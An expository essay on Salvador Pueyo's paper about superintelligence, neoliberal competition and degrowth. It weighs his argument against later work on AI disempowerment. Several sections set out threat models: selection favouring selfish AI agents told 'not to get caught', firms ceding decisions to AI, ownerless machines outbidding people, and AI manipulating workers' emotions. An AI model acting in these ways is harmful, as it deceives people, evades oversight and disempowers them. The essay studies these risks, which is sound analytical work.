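# Salvador Pueyo on superintelligence, the neoliberal growth economy and degrowth

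## The paper and the debate it entered

In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2018), the ecologist Salvador Pueyo argues that an artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than people could be disastrous for humanity and the rest of the biosphere, even if engineers give it exactly the goals they intend. He attributes the danger to the economy in which the AI would be used, where firms compete to grow and nothing guarantees a place for workers, or even for managers and shareholders. He proposes degrowth, a planned and democratic reduction of production and consumption in rich economies, and hopes that economic elites will support it once they understand that they are in danger too.

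### Pueyo and the publication of the paper

Pueyo wrote the article while in the University of Barcelona's department of evolutionary biology, ecology and environmental sciences. He was also a member of Research & Degrowth, a Barcelona group that studies and promotes degrowth. A later staff page, *Salvador Pueyo*, lists him at CREAF, a Catalan centre for ecological research, and gives his doctorate as biology. His argument reflects that training, since he analyses an economy much as an ecologist would analyse a forest.

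Four years earlier, in *Ecological Econophysics for Degrowth* (2014), Pueyo had proposed combining two unorthodox kinds of economics. Ecological economics treats the economy as a physical process inside a limited environment. Econophysics applies the methods physicists use for large sets of molecules to large sets of people and firms. The combination attracted him because it deals with outcomes nobody plans. Recessions, for instance, recur under capitalism but are hard to deduce from the behaviour of single firms and households. He asks whether a simple model of spreading wildfire might help explain them.

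A short passage in Pueyo's 2014 article, *Ecological Econophysics for Degrowth*, contains an early version of the argument he made in 2018. It describes a global economy that increasingly runs "on its own, under nobody's control", in which states cannot hold on to mobile capital and firms are subject to something like natural selection. If information technology kept advancing at its current pace, he wrote, computers would very soon outperform people even at managing firms, and would then outcompete them. Others, including Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, had worried about losing control of computers. Pueyo thought they had usually overlooked the role of the economic and political system, which the 2018 article examines.

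References to the article give different years, so it can look like several texts. Pueyo submitted it to the *Journal of Cleaner Production* in January 2016 and revised it that November, and the journal accepted it on 23 December. The accepted manuscript circulated with the year 2017, the printed volume appeared in October 2018, and *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* reached arXiv, a free repository of research papers, in May 2019. The degrowth.info website's library lists it under 2016, which is arguably the most informative date because Pueyo developed the argument before chatbots built on large language models reached the public.

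The printed volume was a special issue on degrowth and technology. ITAS's *Degrowth and technology* (2018), a notice from the Karlsruhe institute of one of the editors, presents it as the first in-depth collection on the subject and describes an intense debate between enthusiasts and sceptics of technology. Weiss and Cattaneo (2017), in *Degrowth*, reviewed 91 academic articles from 2006 to 2015 and found that technology had received little attention, and that authors who discussed it often saw it as a cause of environmental problems rather than a solution. Pueyo's paper on superintelligence is unusual in the issue. Many contributors wrote about things that already existed, and *Table articles special issue Degrowth and Technology* lists community bicycle workshops, the Fairphone and Dutch fracking among the topics. Others, as in *It's not (all) about efficiency* (2018), returned to older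 critics of technology such as Ivan Illich and Lewis Mumford.

### The terms of the argument

Pueyo uses "AI" to mean computational procedures that sense, learn, reason and decide automatically. The systems he knew were narrow. Chess programs, for example, had been beating human world champions since 1997 but could only play chess. A superintelligence would outperform people in most or all dimensions of intelligence, so it would pursue virtually any goal more effectively than they do. This definition does not require it to be conscious or to have good sense about which goals are worth pursuing.

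As a sign that the idea deserved attention, Pueyo cited a survey from 2012 and 2013 that asked AI experts when they expected human-level machine intelligence, a lower bar than superintelligence. The median estimates were a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades, but researchers still disagree about when machines will match the best human experts in every field.

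Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals that its makers or users intend. This definition doesn't restrict the goals, so an aligned system can still do great harm to everyone else. Pueyo asks whether a superintelligence "perfectly aligned with capitalist markets" would be good for people.

Pueyo follows the historian of economics Philip Mirowski in defining neoliberalism. Under neoliberal policy, government's main task is to create and support capitalist markets and otherwise leave them alone. Pueyo also cites the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that markets can process more information than people can, which gives neoliberals a reason to let markets make decisions. The definition of neoliberalism describes a pure type, and actual governments tax and regulate much more than it allows. Pueyo chooses it because he regards neoliberal policy as the fullest expression of capitalist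 values.

Pueyo attributes two claims to advocates of degrowth. The first is a physical claim that biophysical throughput, the flow of energy and materials through an economy, cannot grow indefinitely. The second is a judgement that growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the money value of what an economy produces in a year, is not always desirable, for social as well as environmental reasons. They are therefore not simply calling for a smaller GDP, as the word "degrowth" suggests. Pueyo grants that GDP could in principle keep rising within the physical limit, since people could trade more and more online services without using more energy or materials.

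In 2014, Pueyo gave a political reason for not simply limiting throughput and ignoring GDP. He wrote that whether GDP can grow while throughput falls is hotly debated, but that governments that feel obliged to raise GDP will find it hard to reduce throughput. Kallis, Hickel and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in *Post-growth*. They use "post-growth" as an umbrella term for several schools, including degrowth, that reject GDP growth as an objective, and they explain that degrowth scholars regard a lower GDP as a probable result of using fewer resources, not as the aim.

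Degrowth is also distinct from recession, in which output falls without anyone having chosen it. *Ecological Econophysics for Degrowth* describes a smooth, equalising decline in which the richest people and countries cut back the most and everybody keeps an acceptable level of consumption. The same fall in throughput could come about through collapse, a series of recessions, or the gradual exclusion "to the death" of a growing part of the world's population while others stay affluent. The physical quantities might look alike in all these cases, but degrowth differs in that people decide on it democratically and share the burden according to their means. Some 20% of the articles Weiss and Cattaneo reviewed, however, treated degrowth mainly as something that ecological or social limits will impose. The rest treated it as a policy to adopt in advance, as Pueyo does.

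### Friendly and hostile superintelligence

Pueyo traces the long prehistory of the superintelligence debate in a chronology in the supplementary material. It begins in 1863, when the novelist Samuel Butler, writing as Cellarius, published "Darwin among the Machines" in a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. Butler wrote that machines were evolving incomparably faster than living things, and that unless people abandoned industry, they would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which a machine repeatedly improves itself. Vernor Vinge built on this in 1993 to predict a "singularity", a break in human history that would come with superhuman intelligence. The entries after 2000 mostly concern institutes, bestselling books and donors.

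Pueyo traces the framework of the current discussion to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in California, who wrote in 2001 about how to create a "friendly AI". In this framework, the first superintelligences will be either friendly or hostile, depending on their goals. Most authors expected the best imaginable consequences from friendly ones and the worst from hostile ones. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* (2014) became the standard reference on the topic, argued that such a radical innovation was less likely to have intermediate outcomes. These authors use "hostile" without implying malice. They attribute hostility mostly to goals that were badly specified or programmed, or that changed after the programming, and less often to an illicit group building a dangerous machine on purpose.

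People in the superintelligence debate saw economics mainly as a source of good news. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, later a director of engineering at Google, wrote in 2005 that an open free-market system gives the best chance of aligning AI with human interests. The economist Robin Hanson expected a superintelligent economy to grow at ten or more times the traditional rates. If annual growth rose from 3% to 30%, an economy would double in less than three years instead of about 23.

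Pueyo objects that this way of dividing the matter turns a political question into a technical one. If bad outcomes come from badly specified goals, it is up to programmers to prevent them, and the task for research is to match the machine's goals to the programmer's. Nobody has to ask what the programmer's employer wants, or what competition forces the employer to want. Pueyo could agree that the technical problem is hard and important, accept every warning that alignment researchers have given, and still hold that their success would not be enough.

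Pueyo's objection is stronger against some of its targets than others. It is weaker against Yudkowsky, whose 2001 work was subtitled "The Analysis and Design of Benevolent Goal Architectures". Benevolence requires much more than obedience, so a machine that served markets while people starved would hardly be friendly in Yudkowsky's sense. The objection is stronger against research that measures alignment by the programmer's wishes, which according to Pueyo was most of the research at the time. The disagreement with Kurzweil is different, because Kurzweil did consider the economic system and thought well of it.

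Pueyo also accuses some people of technocracy, a term he takes from Christian Kerschner and Melf-Hinrich Ehlers's classification of attitudes to technology. He applies it to those who would have experts decide the future of AI and keep the public out. The notes to the chronology list his examples. The clearest is the Singularity Institute's project, which he calls a "one-sided attempt" to develop a device that would replace human governance. He also quotes a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence from 2008 and 2009, whose members wanted AI researchers to take a leading role in moral and legal issues "(and not leave it to others!)".

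Other instances are weaker. When Elon Musk gave $10 million in January 2015 for research on keeping AI beneficial, some commentators guessed that he wanted to forestall hostile public opinion, and Pueyo's note rests on that guess. Pueyo also counts a 2015 open letter against autonomous weapons, because it openly aimed to prevent a public backlash against AI. But thousands of researchers signed the letter publicly, and it called for an international ban, which only governments can agree on. The same chronology lists two bestsellers and a widely read article by Stephen Hawking and three other scientists, so by 2015 the people leading the discussion were not keeping it to themselves.

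### What the thought experiment assumes

To show that alignment would not be enough, Pueyo imagines superintelligence emerging in a thoroughly neoliberal world after researchers have solved the technical side of the alignment problem. He also assumes that politics does not hold markets back and that technology is so advanced that technical difficulties scarcely limit production, although physical limits remain, especially on energy. These assumptions let him isolate competition between firms and ask where it would lead, much as physicists leave out friction to study the effect of gravity by itself.

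Pueyo asks readers to accept only that such a future has a probability too large to neglect, which he thinks is enough to rule out complacency. He does not forecast it, writing that the uncertainty is "vast" and that there is "little predictability" to what superintelligence would bring. For a session at a degrowth summer school in July 2018, he presented the same material as open questions, including "Will anybody be in command?" and whether a technologically advanced capitalism might harm even capitalists.

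Pueyo himself calls the scenario a political extreme, so the argument can't be dismissed just because no government is as neoliberal as the scenario requires. Stronger objections are that the bad outcome doesn't follow even in the extreme case, or that it doesn't carry over to economies with taxes, labour law and competition authorities. The second objection is important because Pueyo wants practical conclusions, and a result about an extreme supports them only if something like it holds in milder conditions. In the extreme case, the argument depends mostly on what he calls economic selection, the process by which firms that grow faster come to make up more of the economy. Nobody in the scenario programs a machine to put growth before people, so Pueyo has to derive that goal from competition alone.

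## How competition could make growth the goal of automated firms

The argument from competition takes up only a few dense paragraphs of *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*. Set out in order, it has five premises:

1. Firms that grow fastest come to dominate the economy.
2. A firm's growth depends on its retained earnings, the part of its earnings in a period that it keeps after wages, depreciation, payments to capital owners and taxes.
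3. As decisions pass from people to machines, human preferences restrain firms less.
4. Neoliberal institutions remove the political limits on how firms pursue growth.
5. Very advanced technology removes the technical limits.

The conclusion is that each firm's growth becomes its effective goal, though nobody programmed it.

A firm can have growth as its "effective" goal without wanting to grow. Grasses don't wish to leave seeds, yet most look designed to do so, because plants that left few seeds have few descendants. Pueyo thinks markets act on firms in a similar way. The premises about growth and earnings explain the pressure to grow, and those about machines, institutions and technology explain why the usual restraints would be missing. A reader who doubts that political restraints will ever disappear can therefore still accept a weaker conclusion, that economies tend towards growth and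 something has to keep counteracting that tendency.

### Whose goal growth is

Pueyo relies on economists who hold that firms tend to maximise their growth rate, rather than their profit as textbook economics assumes. He names John Kenneth Galbraith, who wrote about large corporations and their salaried managers, the post-Keynesian Marc Lavoie and the evolutionary economist J. S. Metcalfe. Profit and growth often go together, but a firm that maximised only profit could pay all of it to shareholders and stay the same size. A firm that maximised growth would keep its profit because, according to Galbraith and Lavoie, retained earnings are critical to expansion.

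Pueyo thinks managers' liking for bigger firms is not enough to explain all this. He argues that the management of a big corporation behaves as a system with motives of its own, and that it increasingly includes algorithms that outsiders, and sometimes insiders, can't follow. He adds Galbraith's point that firms partly shape what people want, so a manager's ambitions may themselves be a product of the firm. Metcalfe's evolutionary account avoids the need to identify anyone's motives, because it holds that economic selection favours fast-growing firms whatever the people in them want.

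Pueyo connects this to Hayek's case for preferring the "spontaneous order" of markets to conscious planning. In Hayek's time, people supplied nearly all the knowledge and wants that markets processed. Pueyo observes that firms' automated decision systems are becoming part of markets too, and a market made up of such systems might process far more information than today's while responding to fewer human wants. Hayek's argument would then be much weaker, because it concerns how well markets process information rather than whose wants they meet.

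Pueyo calls the kind of machine that would make a firm's decisions *Machina economicus*, a name he borrows from a 2015 review in *Science* by David Parkes and Michael Wellman. It is the AI that researchers are trying to model on *Homo economicus*, the perfectly rational person of economic theory, who doesn't exist. Parkes said in an interview with Harvard SEAS, his university's engineering school, that work in AI starts by asking what the objectives are and what to optimise. Rationality in this sense leaves the objective open, so a *Machina economicus* could run a hospital for the benefit of its patients. But it would not depart from the objective it was given. A human director might keep a loss-making factory open because she grew up nearby, whereas the machine would do so only if someone had put the town's welfare into its instructions. Pueyo claims that firms whose machines had such instructions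 would grow more slowly and come to matter less.

### The retained-earnings equation

Pueyo writes the retained earnings of all the firms in an economy as follows:

RE = F_E(R, L, K) − w·L − (i + δ)·K − g

The symbols have these meanings:

- RE is the total that firms retain in a given period. Accountants sometimes use the same term for the sum built up over the years, which is a different quantity.
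- F is the production function, which gives the output firms obtain from their inputs. The subscript E stands for environmental conditions that affect output.
- R, L and K are the inputs: natural resources, labour and capital. Capital includes intelligent machines.
- w stands for wages, so w·L is the total wage bill.
- i stands for the dividends and interest that firms pay to households, per unit of capital.
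- δ is depreciation, the rate at which capital loses value.
- g is the net tax that firms pay to governments.

R, L, K, E, w, i and δ are vectors, or lists of numbers, because there are many kinds of labour, machine and resource. The product w·L multiplies the amount of each kind of labour by its wage and adds the results. Dividends and interest that one firm pays to another drop out of the total. Technology has no symbol because Pueyo assumes it affects every term.

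Suppose that output is 100, wages are 55, depreciation is 15, payments to households are 10 and taxes are 12. Firms then retain 8. If output rises by 5% and nothing else changes, they retain 13, which is over 60% more. Because retained earnings are a small difference between large amounts, a modest change in any one term can change them greatly, and a firm that seeks to grow has a reason to try to shift all the terms in its favour at once. Pueyo uses this accounting to derive consequences for wages, owners and nature.

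The equation doesn't show selection, because it adds all firms together and selection depends on differences between them. A firm can grow by taking customers from a rival without adding to the total. Pueyo acknowledges that maximising each firm's growth may not maximise the growth of the whole economy. Similarly, trees in a forest put much of their wood into tall trunks to escape each other's shade, but the forest as a whole gets no more light.

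### Two firms over fifty years

A small example shows how strong the effect can be. Two firms each start with capital of 100 and earn 10% a year on it. One pays its owners 6% of its capital each year and so grows at 4%. The other pays out nothing and grows at 10%. After 50 years the first has about 711 and the second about 11,739, or about 94% of the total. The growth rate of their combined capital has risen from 7% to nearly 9.7%, although neither firm has changed its policy. Someone who saw only the combined rate might wrongly conclude that businesses had become more intent on growth.

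The example leaves out several possibilities. A firm that pays dividends can still borrow or sell new shares, and its owners may reinvest their dividends. If they invested every payment elsewhere at 10%, their wealth would also reach 11,739, so dividends slow the growth of capital only to the extent that people spend them. New firms can enter with a better product and outgrow both. A slow-growing firm can buy a fast-growing one. Returns may also fall as a firm grows and runs out of good investments, whereas the example keeps them at 10% forever.

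Shareholders who received nothing for decades could sell at a profit if the share price rose, but they could also dismiss the managers and demand their money. Pueyo answers that firms without effective owners, or owned only by other firms, would face no such demand and would probably outcompete the rest. His answer depends on such firms being able to get started and raise capital.

### How strongly real markets select

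In *Corporate performances and market selection. Some comparative evidence*, Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues measured how closely profitability and growth were related among French manufacturers from 1989 to 2004 and Italian ones from 1991 to 2004, all with at least 20 employees. They defined growth as the yearly change in sales after inflation, and profitability as value added minus labour costs, as a share of sales. More profitable firms tended to grow faster, but in most industries profitability accounted for only about 5% of the variance in growth rates. The link remained weak when they averaged the figures over four or five years.

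Productivity, by contrast, was a good predictor of profitability, but the more productive firms had little advantage in growth. Bottazzi and colleagues drew two conclusions that are awkward for Pueyo. They took the results as evidence against the idea that profits feed growth, and also against theories from the 1960s and 1970s, close to Galbraith's, in which managers sacrifice profit for growth.

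Still, the study tests something slightly different from his premise. It measures profit before interest, taxes and dividends, which doesn't distinguish a firm that keeps its earnings from one that gives them away. The two firms in the example are equally profitable, so profitability would explain none of the difference in their growth, even though one nearly crowds out the other. The study's authors also acknowledge that it covers too short a period to show what happens over several decades.

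A more serious difficulty is that a lead builds up over fifty years only if the same firms keep growing faster. Bottazzi and colleagues note that differences between firms in levels, such as productivity, last a long time, but differences in rates of change often fade sooner. If fast growth passes from firm to firm, no one policy takes over the economy.

Selection can also work by driving firms out of business. In *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?*, Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri (2017) studied new US firms and found that the more productive ones were more likely to survive. Relative profitability had no significant effect on survival, and firms' relative fitness explained only a modest part of the variation in exits. Market selection therefore exists but is much weaker than a simple analogy with natural selection would suggest.

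Pueyo could reply that this weakness is specific to firms run by people. Bottazzi and colleagues suspect that unequal firms coexist because information is imperfect and managers settle for good-enough results. Superintelligent managers would presumably overcome both problems. But the researchers also point to separate submarkets, which automation wouldn't obviously remove. Ferrari and Fiat, for example, both make cars but hardly compete for the same buyers. Selection might well become stronger in Pueyo's scenario, but the existing data can't show by how much.

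Pueyo's case may be stronger if selection acts inside firms. Bottazzi and colleagues think much of it already does, as managers replace old production processes with better ones. Software that pursued growth could spread this way if firms copied it from successful rivals, without any firm having to go bankrupt.

### Whether there is time, and whether the race would last

The speed of selection depends on the gap between growth rates. If the slower firm in the example grew at 9% instead of 4%, its rival would have only about 61% of the total after 50 years and would need some 300 years to reach 94%. If superintelligence raised growth tenfold, as Hanson thought it might, the original two firms would grow at 40% and 100% a year, and the faster one would reach 94% in about eight years.

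Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection depends on the number of generations rather than years, and that AI systems might go through many generations in minutes. This applies more readily to software than to firms. A company can replace its planning program overnight, but Pueyo's mechanism works through the accumulation of capital, such as power stations, which take much longer to build. Fast selection would therefore have to come mostly from firms changing their software.

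Selection also needs several competitors. Once one firm holds nearly everything, it no longer has to grow to survive. A single AI that gained control early would end the competition before selection had much effect, and the outcome would then depend on that AI's own goals. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had this situation in mind, and in it the technical problem of alignment is decisive after all. Pueyo's argument thus applies to a future with many powerful systems, and he says little about why we should expect one.

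Hendrycks expects capable systems to spread gradually, because companies, armies and individuals will want versions suited to their own purposes, and because varied groups tend to make better decisions than a single system. A government could end the competition between its own firms by taking them over. But governments also compete, and one that slowed its industry could fall behind a rival, so the pressure would return between states unless they agreed to limit it. Pueyo considers that automated firms might cooperate on a shared problem such as scarce resources, but he sees no reason why they would then give any of those resources to people.

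### Two later arguments of similar shape

Hendrycks, who works at the Center for AI Safety, states the conditions for natural selection more exactly than Pueyo does, drawing on the biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals must vary, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes, so firms meet them if they differ in how much profit they retain, stick to their policies and grow at different rates as a result. The French and Italian evidence raises doubts mainly about how strong and lasting those differences in growth are.

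Hendrycks applies the conditions to AI agents rather than firms, and he expects selection to favour selfish agents, meaning those that spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. In one of his examples, some companies tell their agents not to break the law and others tell theirs not to get caught. Agents given the second instruction have more options, so they generally do better and more companies use them. He also argues that giving every AI a correct goal isn't enough, because many agents pursuing their own goals can produce an outcome that none of them sought. Pueyo's argument has the same structure, but Hendrycks recommends different remedies, namely safety research, regulation, international cooperation and a "Leviathan" of cooperating AIs that would restrain the selfish ones.

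In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich object that AI development looks more like domestication. People choose which systems to keep, and they can look ahead and favour obedience, as breeders did with dogs. Boudry and Friederich accept that selfishness could evolve if AIs reproduced and competed without human direction. Boudry returned to the debate in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026).

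The domestication objection is weaker against Pueyo, who already assumes that the machines are obedient. In his scenario, they serve a firm that is itself under pressure to grow. Hendrycks similarly says that people who select AIs to stay competitive are hardly making a free choice. Domestication would help against the danger Pueyo describes only if the people selecting the AIs were free enough to choose a system that made their firm grow more slowly.

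Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, come closest to Pueyo. They write that society can drift away from human interests even while each AI "successfully follows the local specification of its goals". They expect competition to push firms into handing decisions about investment and supplies to AI, because firms that insist on close human oversight would fall behind. Unlike Pueyo's, their argument doesn't depend on superintelligence or a neoliberal world. It assumes only that AI improves gradually and that machines eventually replace people in most roles.

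Kulveit and colleagues also explain more fully why economies have served people tolerably well so far. Firms need people as customers and workers, and this dependence protects people even when nobody intends it to. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP in the United States, and about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. They extend the point to governments, which need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and to culture, which has always depended on human minds. A state that lived on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens, much as some oil states do now.

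Pueyo assumes there are no political limits, which is the weakest part of his argument for readers who don't live under anything close to pure neoliberalism. Kulveit and colleagues strengthen it by describing how the limits that exist today might wear down. Wealthier firms would have more money to influence law and public opinion, and weaker laws would make them wealthier still.

Neither Hendrycks nor Kulveit and colleagues cite Pueyo, and there is no evidence that he influenced them. Kulveit and colleagues cite Hendrycks, and another forerunner of their work is Scott Alexander's essay "Ascended Economy", about automated companies that trade mainly with each other, which appeared in 2016, the year Pueyo was revising his article. Several people seem to have reached similar conclusions independently, which isn't surprising because the idea of competition as natural selection was already familiar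 in economics and biology.

Arguments of this kind also share a weakness. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which discusses Kulveit and colleagues, points out that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people steadily lose power. Pueyo assumes something similar when he lets technology advance until it hardly limits firms. Yet the firms that develop AI depend for now on human customers, investors and public order, and a depression or a revolt could halt their work before they could do without people.

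## What would happen to nature, workers and owners

Pueyo goes through the retained-earnings equation term by term to work out how firms bent on growth would affect everyone and everything else. He starts with natural resources (R) and environmental conditions (E), where physical limits still apply.

### Energy, materials and waste heat

People who hope for ever more energy usually look to nuclear fusion. In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, Pueyo points out that fusion would help only if it delivered far more energy than obtaining it required. Nearly all the energy people used would still end up as heat, and enough heat would warm the planet without any greenhouse gases. Solar power stations in space would have the same drawback, because they would send down energy that would otherwise miss the Earth.

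Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. Waste heat equal to 1% of that sunlight would warm the planet nearly as strongly as human emissions do now. By a rough calculation, energy use would have to rise sixtyfold to reach that point, which would take about 140 years at 3% annual growth but only about 16 years at 30%, the tenfold acceleration that Hanson imagined. Pueyo therefore expects superintelligence to loosen the limits on growth at first, and faster growth to reach the new limits quickly.

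Pueyo argues that very advanced technology would turn most shortages of materials into shortages of energy. With enough energy, firms could recover metals scattered through seawater or waste and make substitutes for products from overexploited species. A convincing substitute for tuna would meet market demand, but it would not restore tuna populations.

Computers depend on elements that are becoming scarcer, which might limit how many intelligent machines firms could build, but not necessarily what each machine can do. Pueyo compares this to an ecosystem that has reached its environmental limits, where total production levels off but species that process more information often replace those that process less. GDP could also keep rising through online services, but nothing guarantees that people would benefit.

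Recent economic models of advanced AI often leave such limits out. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, assume that energy won't limit growth, reasoning that enough investment can resolve or work around some of the constraints. If they are right, people and machines would compete much less for energy, and several of Pueyo's conclusions about people would be weaker.

### Efficiency and the rebound effect

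Superintelligent firms would waste very little. They could get more output from the same resources, and they could reduce depreciation (δ) by making equipment last longer, except where competition forced them to replace it early. Pueyo doesn't expect this to protect nature, because using a resource more efficiently can increase its total use, which is known as the rebound effect. For example, if a machine needs half as much energy per task but firms run three times as many tasks, energy use rises by 50%.

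Rebounds are usually limited because people eventually have enough. A family with a more efficient boiler may heat the house more, but only until it is comfortable. A firm that maximises growth has no such stopping point and invests whatever it saves in expanding. Pueyo therefore thinks extreme efficiency could cause an extreme rebound and widespread ecological disruption, unless laws or physical limits stopped it.

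There is little evidence on this point for today's AI. Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill (2026), in *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being*, reviewed 523 studies of AI's environmental effects and found that 82% were positive overall. But most of the studies examined single applications, such as smart electricity grids. Only 11% examined wider effects on behaviour and institutions, and 53% of those were positive. Fewer than 20 of the 523 dealt with rebound at this wider level, and research on such effects is mostly conceptual.

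Luna Carmeno and colleagues report that AI's total electricity use has kept growing even as AI has become more efficient. They cite a projection that it will reach 200 to 400 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, about 1% of the world's present electricity use. This fits a rebound but doesn't prove one, since demand for AI would probably have grown anyway. Similarly, Lange and colleagues concluded that digitalisation increases energy consumption overall, according to *Modest, artistic, and radical solutions to the environmental impact of image-generating machine learning* (Marks, MacCormack and Li, 2026). An ordinary rebound is therefore quite plausible, but the extreme one depends on firms behaving as they do in Pueyo's scenario.

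### Why people might keep working for very little

Pueyo thinks human labour might survive superintelligence if energy and materials became the main costs, although many writers on the subject expected machines to put nearly everyone out of work. Human bodies are made of common elements that nature recycles, and they run on about 100 watts, whereas most machines need materials that are running out. A firm might therefore prefer a person to a robot for sorting parcels, especially at first, when billions of people are already available. He admits that firms might instead learn to build machines from more sustainable materials, or combine machines with living tissue.

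Workers who kept their jobs would not be well off. Machines would do the work that needs the most thought, and firms would organise the rest to get as much as possible out of each worker. Pueyo expects wages to fall to the minimum people need to survive and work, or to zero if machines cost even less.

Part of his explanation is that firms influence what people want. He cites evidence that advertising leads people to work longer hours for lower wages, and he expects AI to become much better at manipulating emotions, until people are addicted to both consumption and work. These two addictions don't fit together well, because firms have little reason to advertise to people who can afford only food and shelter. They would still have a reason to make workers feel loyal to the company.

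Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, gives a more precise account of wages, using a formal model of an economy in which AI can do every kind of work, given enough computing power. Wages don't fall to zero, because computing power that firms use for one task isn't available for another. But if a machine can do an hour of bookkeeping with $3 of computing, no firm will pay a bookkeeper more than $3 an hour. As computing capacity grows, output grows but wages don't, so labour's share of income shrinks towards zero.

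Restrepo nevertheless finds that workers as a group would earn more than they did before AI. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so in an efficient economy their total wages can't be lower than what they would earn there. The proof holds only if computing and human skill are the only scarce inputs. Restrepo accepts that it fails if the zone also has to compete with AI firms for land and energy, but he adds that AI would help to expand the supply of both. Although he expects the combined income from wages and scarce resources to rise in any case, a worker who owns no land could still lose.

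The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz make the same distinction in their models of machines that replace workers perfectly. If firms can make more of everything they need, wages may hold steady while labour's share of income disappears. If land or another input is fixed, competition drives up its price, real wages fall and the owners of that input collect the gains.

They also consider intelligent machines that no human owns. Such machines could outbid people for land and energy until many people could no longer afford to raise children, and the population would shrink without any violence. Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes a precedent for low wages in the centuries before industrialisation, when land was scarce, people earned just enough to survive and "the marginal human was dispensable". Pueyo's forecast for wages is therefore reasonable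 if something essential stays scarce, but much less so if machines can make everything abundant.

### A tiny share of a vast output

Bostrom is more hopeful. He argues that if total output became astronomically large, even a tiny share would be a fortune. Pueyo objects that this depends on what the money can buy. If someone's income rises from 50 to 100 while the price of essentials such as food and housing rises from 1 to 10 per unit, their income buys only 10 units of essentials instead of 50. GDP could soar over the same period, driven by virtual services. Pueyo's real-world example is biofuels, which played a part in recent famines because they compete with food for crops and land.

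*Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) uses a model to examine whether essentials would really become more expensive. In the model, machines make one good ever more cheaply, while another good, such as land, is in fixed supply. Automation raises the price of land only if people spend less in total on the automated good, which leaves them more to spend on land. If the automated good becomes 90% cheaper and people buy five times as much, their spending on it halves and land becomes more expensive, but if they buy twenty times as much, their spending doubles and land becomes cheaper.

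So the price rise that worries Pueyo is possible but not inevitable. However, the automated good in Song's model uses no land, while real data centres and robot factories need land and electricity. Demand for their products could therefore make essentials more expensive in cases where they get cheaper in the model.

The same model shows a gap in Bostrom's argument. Once people have bought what they want of the automated good, their share of the land depends on their share of the remaining purchasing power and of land ownership. Someone with a millionth of each gets a millionth of the land, however rich the economy becomes. Bostrom is right about anything machines can multiply, which might include food if they learn to grow it with much less land and energy, but his argument doesn't hold for things in fixed supply.

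### Who would buy the output

The remaining terms are payments to owners (i) and taxes (g). Pueyo expects firms that pay owners nothing to outgrow the others, which would bring i down to zero. Taxes would fall to whatever governments could negotiate with firms in return for serving markets. Governments would still watch and coerce people, with much better technology. Human politicians might stay in office while machines made more and more of the decisions.

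An illustration shows how much firms could gain from all this, even if output stayed the same:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 100 |
| Wages | 55 | 5 |
| Payments to owners | 15 | 0 |
| Depreciation | 12 | 12 |
| Taxes | 13 | 8 |
| Retained by firms | 5 | 75 |

Retained earnings rise fifteenfold only if somebody still buys the output, worth 100. Before the change, households received 70 and could buy most of it. Now they receive 5 and governments receive 8, so firms have to buy the other 87 from each other: 12 to replace worn-out equipment and 75 to expand. Pueyo accepts that demand would consist almost entirely of firms' investment, which would "serve no purpose" but persist because of economic selection. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) thinks GDP might instead shrink dramatically if machines replaced people.

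In 1937 the mathematician John von Neumann published a model of something close to an economy without consumers. In the model, workers receive only the necessities of life, owners consume nothing, and the whole surplus goes back into production. For example, robots could build power stations and more robots, and the power stations could run the robots. If the economy begins a year with 100 of each and ends it with 110, firms can sell the extra ten of each to one another and put them to work, and a year later there will be 121 of each. Growth can continue at 10% a year as long as firms produce the two in the right proportions.

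Von Neumann assumed, though, that natural resources were unlimited, and Pueyo assumes the opposite. Once energy runs short, extra robots stand idle and firms with 75 to invest have little worth buying. They might spend it outbidding each other for resources, or they might stop investing, and then sales would collapse. Real firms also cut investment when they expect poor sales, which von Neumann's model leaves out. Pueyo's economy is therefore coherent while it has room to expand, but he doesn't explain how it would keep going at the physical limits he expects it to reach.

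### Whether managers and owners would lose too

Pueyo's boldest claim is that the people in charge would fare no better than their workers. This is easier to believe of managers, because they are employees and owners would have good reason to replace them with cheaper and better AI. Growiec and Prettner, like Kulveit and colleagues, expect competition to force firms to hand decisions to AI. Owners are in a stronger position, because they can collect an income without doing anything.

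If the technical problem of alignment is solved, as Pueyo assumes, the machines might simply go on paying their owners. Paul Christiano, in *Machine intelligence and capital*, observes that machines, unlike people, can probably be owned and controlled by their producers. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* warns of a "locked-in ruling caste", roughly the opposite of what Pueyo fears. Carvalho also expects elites to stay in control, and thinks they might see no reason for everyone else to exist.

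Pueyo relies here on his argument that ownerless firms would outcompete the rest. He adds that owners are losing their economic function of deciding where capital goes, since automated systems already accounted for half to two thirds of US share trading when he wrote. He compares people who drew profits from such firms to parasites, which die in large numbers and survive by breeding fast. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) similarly concludes that in a competitive AI economy people would not by default remain a class living off their property.

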